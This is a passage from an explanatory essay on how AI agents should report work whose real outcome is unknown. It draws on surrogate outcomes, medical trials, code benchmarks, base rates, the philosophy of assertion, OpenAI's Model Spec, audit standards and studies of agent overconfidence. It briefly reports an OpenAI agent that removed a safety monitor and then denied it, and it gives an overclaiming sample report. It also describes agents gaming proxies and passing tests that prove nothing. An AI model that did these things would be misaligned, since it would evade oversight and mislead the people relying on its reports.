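- **Unconfoundedness:** once X is taken into account, nothing that affects the outcome also influences who gets the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** the short-term measures together meet Prentice's criterion.
- **Comparability:** the relation between the short-term measures and the outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

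The analyst can't check these assumptions with only the two datasets the method needs, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses a common violation of these assumptions, in which an unrecorded trait affects both the surrogate and the final outcome. On the sign-up page, a visitor's income could be such a trait.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed people for nine years after random assignment. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over the 36 quarters. They checked whether they could have predicted this from only the first few quarters of Riverside data and full histories from three other places.

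| Quarters of Riverside data | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice as large. But six quarters is a long wait, and with only one quarter of data the index was badly off. With the complete records, the researchers could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed, but comparability failed by a small but statistically clear margin. Without assuming surrogacy, the data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. The estimate was good, but most of its apparent precision came from assumptions that an analyst in the second year could not have verified.

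The method has also worked on revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing which customers to target based on their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

Companies often use a simpler measure, an early reading of the outcome itself. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities agreed that, in their experience, this early reading is hard to beat and short-term effects seldom point in the wrong direction. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. In the job-training data, too, the early effect had the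 right sign, though the wrong size. An agent with access to billing data would therefore do better to count first-week subscriptions than clicks, and could trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

The exceptions mostly involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from users. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Retention is also hard to measure in a short test if customers decide whether to renew only every 30 days, as many subscribers do. These experts were describing randomised experiments, so their confidence does not apply to a rise in subscriptions that an agent sees without a control group.

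The workshop's warning that improving a proxy can make it less predictive applies especially to agents. Suppose that users who return after seven days have usually stayed for the long term. A team that sends everyone a notification on the seventh day will raise the number who return, but it no longer has reason to expect that those users will stay. An agent that has to improve a proxy may find such shortcuts without looking for them.

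### A proxy that improved while patients died

After a heart attack, some patients have extra, irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this prevented deaths. Patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress were randomly given either a drug or a placebo.

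The investigators stopped the trial early for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo.

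The drugs suppressed the beats, as doctors could see. They also affected survival in some other way that the proxy did not capture, which Prentice's criterion rules out.

Earlier experience with the drugs had not revealed the danger either. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that earlier company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of it, although CAST found it with 725 patients on the drugs. Some people die after a heart attack whatever they take, so extra deaths are hard to recognise without a placebo group.

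A sign-up page can fail in the same way, with less at stake. If the new page hides the price until the last step, more visitors may click and start the form, but more may also cancel in the first month. The workshop's experience suggests that such reversals are rare among ordinary product changes. When one happens, though, the agent's report will look especially good because the proxy has improved.

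### Do passing tests mean that people will use the code?

For software, researchers can compare a check's result with what people later decide. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, made this comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects and automated tests grade the fixes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, without knowing who had written each one, and decided whether they would accept them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main makes it part of the project.)

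About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR scaled the agents' results to allow for inconsistency among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem. *Research Update* (2025), an earlier METR comparison, found that agents on 18 tasks often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood.

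Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that benchmark tests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them for one particular solution.

The rate of one half may not hold for current agents. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR's *Notes* list no later comparison as of 16 November 2026. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. A merge also does not show adoption, since users may ignore a feature that maintainers have accepted.

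Sometimes a passed test provides almost no evidence even about the agent's own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such a test passes whether or not the fix works, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule.

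### Did the redesign cause the rise?

The 32% was the probability that the redesign raises subscriptions above what they would have been without it, not the probability that subscriptions rise at all.

Suppose the company is growing anyway, so that subscriptions rise in 60% of quarters when a redesign does not help and in 90% when it does. When the agent writes its report, the probability of a rise is

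0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.288 + 0.408 ≈ 0.70

The agent can give a rise a 70% chance and the redesign only a 32% chance of contributing to it. Once the rise has happened, the probability that the redesign contributed goes up to 0.288/0.696, or 41%, so it is still more likely than not that the redesign had no effect.

A control group helps because it is measured in the same quarter. Say the old page turned 5.0% of visitors into subscribers last quarter and the new one turned 5.4% this quarter, which looks like a gain of 0.4 points. If a random half of this quarter's visitors saw the old page and 5.3% of them subscribed, the estimated gain from the redesign is 0.1 points. The price cut or the season produced the other 0.3 points, and it affected both groups.

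A control group makes false alarms much rarer. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, a redesign that makes no difference will look like a winner only 2.5% of the time, compared with 30% for the rise in clicks. If the test is also large enough to detect 80% of the redesigns that work, a win raises the probability that the redesign works from 15% to 85%. Kohavi and colleagues call the remaining 15% chance that it doesn't work the false positive risk. This risk rises to 22% where only 10% of ideas succeed.

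These figures assume a large test. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. For a page that converts 3.7% of visitors, detecting a relative improvement of 10% takes about 41,600 visitors per group. Kohavi and colleagues apply the rule to a published test of a landing page that had supposedly raised conversions by 337%. The old page had converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. Although the result was statistically significant, they calculate that it was more likely false than true, with a false positive risk of 63% even at Microsoft's success rate.

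Stopping a test at the first good result also produces false positives. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) applied a simple early-stopping rule to past experiments. Of the 78 changes that met the rule for launch, 50 would have shown no effect if the experiments had run to the end.

Without a control group, an analyst can try to adjust for everything else that changed, but this is unreliable. The music service Pandora compared several such methods with the results of a 21-month advertising experiment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Kohavi (2016) observed that people used to trusting controlled experiments did not realise how much less they should trust uncontrolled ones.

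An agent that has only a before-and-after comparison can report the size of the rise, whether it began before or after the launch, and anything else that changed at the time, such as a price cut. It has no basis for saying how much of the rise came from the redesign. If the agent points this out before launch, the company can keep the old page for a random half of visitors. After launch, the company can still show the old page to a random group for a few weeks, provided the site has enough visitors for a meaningful comparison.

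## What should the agent claim, and what should it leave open?

A week after launch, the agent that redesigned the sign-up page knows that the tests pass, the page loads in 1.4 seconds, and more visitors click "Subscribe" than before. Given these facts and the invented rates used earlier, the redesign has a 32% chance of raising paid subscriptions. The company asked for subscriptions, so the agent has to decide what, if anything, to write about them.

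### Three policies for the final report

The strictest policy is to report only what the agent has verified. Anyone with the trace can then check the report line by line. This rule would have barred Haiku 4.5 from writing that healthcare organisations had deployed a puzzle game. The company may also know its customers far better than the agent does, so the agent's opinion about subscriptions may add little.

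But the company reads the report to make a decision, and it will form an expectation about subscriptions even if the agent doesn't offer one. If the agent reports that clicks rose, but not how often clicks also rise after a failed redesign, the company has to form that expectation from incomplete evidence. Even a report that contains only verified facts can mislead, because the agent chooses which ones to include. Every number in Epoch's two write-ups came from a real training run, but both write-ups gave the wrong impression.

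A more generous policy lets the agent add a forecast of whether the goal will be met, clearly labeled as one. The agent has just spent hours with the evidence and can combine it in ways a busy reader might not. If the forecast includes a probability, the company can also grade it at the end of the quarter. The main objection is that the number may look better supported than it is. Our 32%, for example, rests partly on guesses. People may also drop the label when they pass the forecast on, so that "about one in three" becomes "the agent expects some growth" in a board meeting.

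The agent could instead withhold any verdict on subscriptions until someone has measured them, and focus on arranging the measurement. Only a measurement can settle the question, and the company might read a hopeful early forecast and decide it doesn't need a test. However, some decisions have to be made before a quarter's data is available, and the agent could use the need for measurement as an excuse not to report evidence it already has.

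### Does an agent have to know what it asserts?

How strict the agent's report should be depends partly on what entitles a person to assert something, which philosophers have debated for decades. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends the demanding rule that people should assert only what they know.

Williamson's best-known evidence is a lottery. Suppose that a million people each hold one ticket, the draw has taken place, and nobody has announced the result. Knowing only the odds, you tell a friend, "Your ticket didn't win." This is 99.9999% likely to be true, but your friend could reasonably object on learning that you were going by the odds. "Your ticket almost certainly didn't win" would have been fine. He concludes that a probability, however high, doesn't entitle you to the flat statement. The rule would also explain why people challenge assertions by asking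 "How do you know?", and why it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining."

The lottery matters most for the sign-up agent when the evidence is good. At 32%, no sensible rule would allow "the redesign will raise subscriptions". But suppose 97 of the company's last 100 redesigns had raised subscriptions. On Williamson's view, the agent still shouldn't write that this one will, because it would be relying on the odds, but it could write that 97 of the last 100 did.

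The same rule applies to the forecast, so the agent can assert "There is a 32% chance" only if it knows that. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that people can know things of this kind, for example that it will probably rain. But the sign-up agent guessed some of the inputs, so it hardly knows that the chance is 32%. It does know that a 15% base rate and those click rates together give 32%, so it satisfies even Williamson's rule if it states the forecast with its assumptions.

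Other philosophers think the rule is too strict. Jennifer Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, imagines a creationist teacher who teaches evolution because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she tells her class, so she doesn't know it either, but she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey proposes that a speaker needs only reasonable grounds for believing a statement, and must make it partly because of those grounds. This version suits AI agents because it depends on the evidence, so we can apply it without first settling whether a language model believes anything.

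Matthew Weiner's *Must We Know What We Say?* (2005) uses predictions to argue that an assertion must be true but need not be known. An experienced naval captain who announces that the French will wait until nightfall to attack seems to do nothing wrong, though he can't know it. The example works partly because the crew know that the captain is giving his judgement, and they know his record. A company that reads "subscriptions will rise" in a list between "tests pass" and "page deployed" has no such cue, and may take the prediction for another checked fact.

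The philosophers' disagreement matters mostly when the evidence is strong but not conclusive. After a randomised test that favours the new page, the probability that the redesign works might be 85%. Lackey's rule might then allow the agent to say "the redesign works", but Williamson's probably wouldn't. The agent can avoid the dispute by reporting the test result and the 15% chance that the redesign doesn't work, which takes one more sentence.

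### How a true report can imply success

A report can follow all of these rules, state only facts the agent knows, and still mislead. For example, if a company asks an agent to increase subscriptions and the agent correctly reports, "The new page is live and all tests pass," the company may well read this as good news about subscriptions.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this happens in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them by giving as much information as the purpose needs, keeping to what is relevant, and asserting only what the speaker has adequate evidence for. They then work out what the speaker must mean if that assumption holds, and Grice called this inferred meaning an implicature. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't claimed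 that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if it were shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open.

The company's reasoning about the report would go roughly like this:

1. I asked for more subscriptions, and this report answers my request.
2. The agent tells me that the page is live and the tests pass.
3. Those facts matter to me only if they bear on subscriptions.
4. The agent would have mentioned any serious doubt about that.
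5. So the agent thinks subscriptions will rise.

Each step is reasonable, but the agent has no grounds for the conclusion. A heading such as "Mission accomplished" or a column of green ticks would make the reader even more likely to reach it.

Silence can also suggest failure. Grice imagines a professor whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the professor must know how good the student is and has chosen not to say. A company that assumes its agent can see the billing data might likewise infer failure from a report that doesn't mention subscriptions. The meaning of an omission depends on what the reader thinks the writer knows, and companies are often unsure what their agents can see.

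A speaker can cancel an implicature. The passer-by can add "but I don't know if it's open", and the agent can add "I have no subscription figures, so I don't know whether this has helped." The agent can verify this from its trace, which contains no query to the billing system. So a report limited to verified facts can still list what the agent didn't check, and it has to do so to avoid misleading readers.

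American perjury law makes the questioner mostly responsible for catching a misleading answer. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal one. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. That is a sensible limit on a criminal charge when a trained opponent is asking the questions, but a poor standard for an agent, whose reader relies on it for help and may not see the report until the session is over. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is not, in general, morally better than lying to them. A company that buys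 advertising because of a false impression loses the same amount whether the agent lied to it or misled it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version treats misleading omissions as a form of lying (OpenAI, 2025). By default, the model shouldn't mislead anyone by stating something false or deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. It should be forthright about "its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a reasonable user might find them surprising or consequential. When there is a lot to disclose, the model should put the key points first and offer a detailed audit trail on request.

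Under a separate OpenAI guideline on uncertainty, the model should generally express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should take more care when the doubt is greater or a mistake would do more harm. Three of the sources of uncertainty OpenAI lists apply to the subscription goal: predictions of future states (next quarter's figure), private information (the billing data) and historical counterfactuals (how the quarter would have gone with the old page). By default, the model should describe its doubt in ordinary language and give percentages only on request, so a company that wants to weigh a forecast against a cost should ask for a number.

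The ban on misleading is stronger than the guideline on uncertainty. Context alone can override the guideline, but a user can lift the ban only by explicit instruction. If a company's status template allows only one line, the agent might therefore be justified in leaving out minor doubts, but not in giving a false impression.

In one of the document's examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rejects a reply that assures the user of forgiveness and approves one in which the model explains that it can't predict her response. The model has almost no evidence in that conversation, so it hides nothing by declining to predict. The sign-up agent does have evidence, so if it wrote only "I can't predict subscriptions", it would be withholding the rise in clicks and the reasons to discount it.

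OpenAI has since revised the document, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The current version came out on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it is now organised around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The document also covers a small, everyday case of an unobserved outcome. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model must not tell users that it has saved, deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know whether it has.

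Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A 32% chance of success calculated from partly guessed inputs would be one such case.

The Model Spec is, in OpenAI's words, "a target for where we want model behavior to go", and the company's models still fall short of it. A week before the latest revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

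### A $50,000 decision

Whether a doubt should change what the user does depends on what the user is deciding. Suppose the company can spend $50,000 on advertising for the new page. If the redesign works, the advertising will bring in $120,000, and if not, it will bring in nothing. The company breaks even when p × 120,000 = 50,000, so it should buy only if the probability p that the redesign works is above 42%. At 32%, the expected result is

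0.32 × 120,000 − 50,000 = −11,600

and the company should keep its money. Whether it does so depends on how the agent reports.

| What the agent writes | What the company may conclude | What the company does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The redesign will raise subscriptions." | Success is almost certain | Buys now | −$11,600 |
| "The page is live, the tests pass and clicks are up." | Success is likely, perhaps 80% | Buys now | −$11,600 |
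| The same sentence, to a sceptical reader | Most redesigns fail, so 15% | Doesn't buy | $0 |
| "There is about a 32% chance that the redesign works." | 32%, which is below 42% | Doesn't buy | $0 |
| "I can't judge this until we have tested it." | Nothing yet | Runs a test and buys if the new page wins | About +$17,100 |

Different readers can make opposite decisions from the same list of verified facts. The sceptical reader gets the right answer here, but partly by luck. If 25% of comparable redesigns worked, the rise in clicks would lift the probability that this one worked to 47%, and buying would gain about $6,500 on average. A reader who ignored the clicks and went by the 25% would miss that gain.

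Testing first gives the best result in the table. With the same kind of randomised test as before (80% detection, 2.5% false alarms), the company has a 25.6% chance (0.32 × 0.80) of buying after a correct win and gaining $70,000, and a 1.7% chance (0.68 × 0.025) of buying after a false win and losing $50,000. The average gain is about $17,100, before the cost of the test.

But this figure assumes that the advertising offer stays open. If the company has to answer by Friday and the agent withholds its judgement, the company will have to guess, and may well guess 80%. The calculation also depends on the 32% chance of success. Had clicks not risen, that chance would have been about 5% and the same test would have been worth about $1,600, which might not cover the cost of running it. Without at least a rough forecast, the company can't tell whether a measurement is worth paying for. The agent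 should therefore give its forecast even when it has good reason to withhold a verdict.

The 32% rests on guesses, and the break-even point of 42% lies inside the earlier range of 19% to 57%. The agent can make the estimate more useful by working out what base rate would justify buying the advertising. With the same invented click rates, the probability reaches 42% when the base rate is about 21%. So the agent could write that the advertising is worth buying now only if more than about a fifth of the company's own past redesigns raised subscriptions. The agent can leave that figure open, since the company may be able to look it up in an afternoon.

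Giving a probability also works better than advising yes or no because the agent seldom knows every decision that will depend on its report. Suppose the company is also considering a $2,000 email campaign that would bring in $20,000 if the redesign works. The campaign breaks even if the redesign has a 10% chance of working, so at 32% the company should go ahead, with an expected gain of $4,400. If the agent had written only "the redesign probably won't help", the company might have turned down both.

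### What auditors and public companies do

Auditors also have to report on things they have only partly checked. The international standard for assurance work, ISAE 3000, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion positively, for example that a company has prepared its figures properly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the figures are materially wrong.

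The sign-up agent could use both forms. After running the full test suite on the live page, it can write that the suite passes. If it has only skimmed a day of error logs, it can write that it saw no failed payments in them. The negative form is easy to abuse, since an agent that checks nothing will also find no problems. A practitioner who gives limited assurance therefore has to summarise the work behind the conclusion, so that readers can judge how much weight to give it. An auditor who can't get enough evidence, and thinks the possible errors are serious and widespread, disclaims an opinion.

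Auditors examine forecasts under a separate standard, ISAE 3400. The auditor typically gives limited assurance that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast, gives an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions, and warns that actual results are likely to differ. The auditor doesn't give an opinion on whether the predicted results will come true. An agent does something similar when it writes "32%, if the base rate is 15% and these click rates are right".

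The comparison with auditors is limited because an auditor examines someone else's figures, while an agent reports on its own work. In that respect, the agent is more like a company's managers, who want their results to look good.

The safe harbour in the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects a company from private investor lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company identified the forecast as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations with investors, and companies would have kept those expectations private if they could be sued over every missed forecast. For the same reason, a developer that punishes agents for every wrong forecast will get agents that don't make forecasts.

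Courts have had to decide which cautions are meaningful, and several of their answers would suit an agent's report:

- Standard warnings that could apply to any company don't count. "Results may vary" tells the reader nothing, whereas "a promotion began in the same week as the redesign" does.
- A company can't present something as a risk when it has already happened. A federal appeals court applied this in 2015 to Harman, a maker of car electronics, which investors accused of warning about its sales in general terms while its stock of navigation devices was already going out of date. Likewise, an agent that has seen payment errors in the logs shouldn't write that errors "could" affect subscriptions.
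- The safe harbour doesn't cover claims about the present, even when they share a sentence with a forecast. Another appeals court made this point in 2008 in a case against Tellabs, a telecoms equipment company. In "the page is working well and will raise subscriptions", the first half needs evidence now.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a case under a different securities law, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they reached it. For example, a company that announces "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. Similarly, "I expect subscriptions to rise" suggests that the agent has looked at something relevant to subscriptions, so the agent should tell the reader if it looked only at load time.

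Agents shouldn't copy every part of the safe harbour. A company can also claim it if investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false, and several courts treat this protection as separate from the one for forecasts with cautions. On that reading, good enough cautions can protect even a forecast that the speaker knew was false. Congress may have had reasons to accept this to limit lawsuits, but a company gains nothing by accepting knowingly false forecasts from its own agent.

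### Three reports on the sign-up page

All three of these reports describe the same week's work. The first overclaims:

> The sign-up redesign is complete and already driving growth! All tests pass, load time is down 55%, and clicks on "Subscribe" are up. The new page will raise paid subscriptions next quarter.

The middle sentence is accurate, which makes the rest more believable. "Already driving growth" is a causal claim based on a week of clicks. The last sentence presents a one-in-three chance as certain, and a company would buy the advertising if it believed this.

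The next report underclaims:

> I made some changes to the sign-up page, which may or may not help. The tests seemed to pass, but I can't guarantee that the page works, so a developer should review everything. Nobody can know what will happen to subscriptions.

This report is also inaccurate, though it might look modest. The agent ran the tests and knows that they passed, but a developer who reads the report may spend a day repeating the work. The report leaves out the load time and the clicks. "Impossible to know" would be equally true at 5%, 32% or 85%, but the company would want to act differently in each case.

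A well-scoped report is longer. In this one, the company has told the agent about the advertising, its traffic and the old page's conversion rate:

> I rewrote the sign-up page and released it to all visitors on 2 March, but I don't yet know whether it raises paid subscriptions. The full test suite passes on the live version, and the page loads in 1.4 seconds, down from 3.1. Clicks on "Subscribe" were higher in the first week than in the week before, but the redesign may not be the cause, because I have no comparison group and don't know whether you ran any promotions that week. I haven't seen any subscription or cancellation figures, because I don't have access to billing. I estimate about a one in three chance that the redesign raises paid subscriptions next quarter. This assumes that 15% of such changes succeed, as at other companies, and relies on my own guesses about how often clicks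 rise after good and bad redesigns. On that estimate I would not buy the $50,000 of advertising yet, but it would be worth buying now if more than about a fifth of your own past redesigns raised subscriptions. To find out whether this one does, we could show the old page to a random half of visitors. With 20,000 visitors a week and a conversion rate of 3.7%, we would need four to five weeks to detect a relative improvement of 10%. I can set this up today if you approve it. Your billing team could then compare the two groups in mid-April and check in early July how many of the new subscribers have stayed.

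If the reader wants only one line, the agent can write, "The page is live and tested, and it has about a one in three chance of raising subscriptions, but there is no billing data yet."

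## How well do agents predict their own success?

The one-in-three estimate in the sign-up report came from a base rate and some guesses about clicks, and anyone who doubts it can redo the calculation. Many companies will skip the calculation and ask the agent how likely it is that its work succeeded. Researchers have tested such answers, mostly on programming tasks and questions with known solutions. The agents were usually too optimistic, and their confidence only weakly predicted which attempts had worked.

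### Ways to get an estimate

Anyone can ask an agent for its probability of success before it starts, partway through, or after it finishes and can review the result. Researchers can also calculate an estimate from the trace, for example from the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. A third approach is to train a small statistical model on the agent's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works, to recognise patterns that tend to go with success.

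Matsnev (2026) explains in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that the main practical difference between the methods is the access they require. Asking the agent how confident it is takes only a prompt and works with any model. Most commercial services don't give customers word probabilities or activations, and a method that learns from past runs also needs a record of which ones succeeded. Running the agent several times and comparing the results multiplies the cost and the wait. A company that rents its model will therefore usually have to ask the agent for its confidence.

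### What agents answer

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates at all three points. They tested agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose tasks need changes to about four files on average. For each attempt, a fresh agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files but not run code.

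Some of these estimators saw only the task. Others reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change), and a third group reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average overestimate before the work (points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Average overestimate after a normal review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
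| Average overestimate after a bug hunt | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a normal review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After a normal review, Gemini gave its patches an average 77% chance of working, but 22% of them worked. Before starting the work, its average estimate was 99%. Across all the models and methods, the errors were mostly overestimates. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimated probabilities of success were at least 0.7, while for successful attempts, 11% were below 0.3.

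A company would have predicted success better from each model's overall success rate than from the agent's own estimates for each patch. Using the overall rate for every task would give Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' best scores across the table's three conditions were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than normal reviews made after it. But with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

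Agents were best calibrated when they looked for bugs, which cost a little over twice as much as a normal review. But an agent can become better calibrated by lowering all its estimates, without learning anything about a particular patch. This seems to have happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 0.11 on successful attempts and 0.12 on failed ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that they found some real flaws, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. Kaddour and colleagues also cut the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate) of GPT's normal reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 with a simple statistical rescaling, which requires past tasks with known results.

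Asking several models doesn't make the prediction reliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but that shared prediction was right only 13% of the time.

### Why seeing the work can make an estimate worse

In principle, more information shouldn't make a forecaster less accurate, because the forecaster can always ignore it. If agents judge their own success less accurately after seeing the patch, they must be misusing the information it gives them.

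Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the agent's attention away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, which was getting a setting's exact name right without a reference. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer thought the logic seemed sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

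Telling a reviewer to look for bugs can reduce this overconfidence. In another task, an agent added one line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier, but this patch also failed. A reviewer without the bug-hunting instruction had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

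Another reason may be that a model fixes the mistakes it notices before it finishes a patch. If the same model then reviews the patch, it will tend to miss the remaining mistakes again, so a bad patch can look as good as a good one.

A model's bias toward its own work is a less likely explanation, since separate agents made the estimates. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

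Agents become less confident as they work, but this doesn't help much in predicting success either. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed, so a company that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

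When the sign-up agent writes its final report, it is in much the same position as the reviewer. It has passing tests and a faster page, but neither is much evidence about subscriptions. The company could ask the agent for a probability of success before it starts, when the natural question is how often such redesigns work, and ask it to explain any higher figure in the final report.

### Estimates from the trace

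Instead of asking, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate an estimate from signs of hesitation in the trace. They call the method Holistic Trajectory Calibration, and it works like this:

1. The agent does a task. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the software records the log-probability, a measure of how likely the model thought that token was.
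2. The software turns these records into 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, and some how much it varies within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the length of the run.
3. A judge marks each run as a success or a failure. In the experiments this was another language model, which agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on a sample.
4. A logistic regression learns from the marked runs how much weight to give each number.
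5. For a new run with numbers x, the estimate is C = σ(w·x + b), where w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

One version of the method discards most of the 48 numbers. On three of the eight benchmarks, it compares with asking the agent as follows:

| Benchmark | Calibration error, asking | Calibration error, trace | AUROC, asking | AUROC, trace |
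|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The large gain in the last row is almost entirely in calibration. The method had probably learned that agents rarely succeed on this exam, and its discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved only slightly. On the other two benchmarks, discrimination improved as well. The most useful single sign was usually in the first or last step, and agents that started or finished shakily tended to fail.

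The learned weights don't always transfer to other tasks. Weights learned on SimpleQA did as well on another set of factual questions as weights learned on that set, but on GPQA their calibration error was 0.304, three times that of weights learned on GPQA itself. On GAIA, the set of assistant tasks with web browsing, a version that learned from seven benchmarks at once had a calibration error of 0.118. Weights learned on GAIA had a slightly higher error of 0.142 but were better at telling successes from failures.

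The six models in these experiments, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers needed access to token probabilities, which ruled out many other models.

Most companies would have too little data to train such a method to predict subscriptions. Zhang and colleagues used between 100 and 400 marked runs for training when they compared their method with alternatives. Few companies have redesigned their sign-up page a hundred times, and each new result would take a quarter to arrive. It's also unclear why hesitation while writing code would be related to whether customers will pay, since the code for a bad idea can be easy to write.

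### Estimates from inside the model

A model's activations may contain information that never appears in its words. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tried two ways of using the activations.

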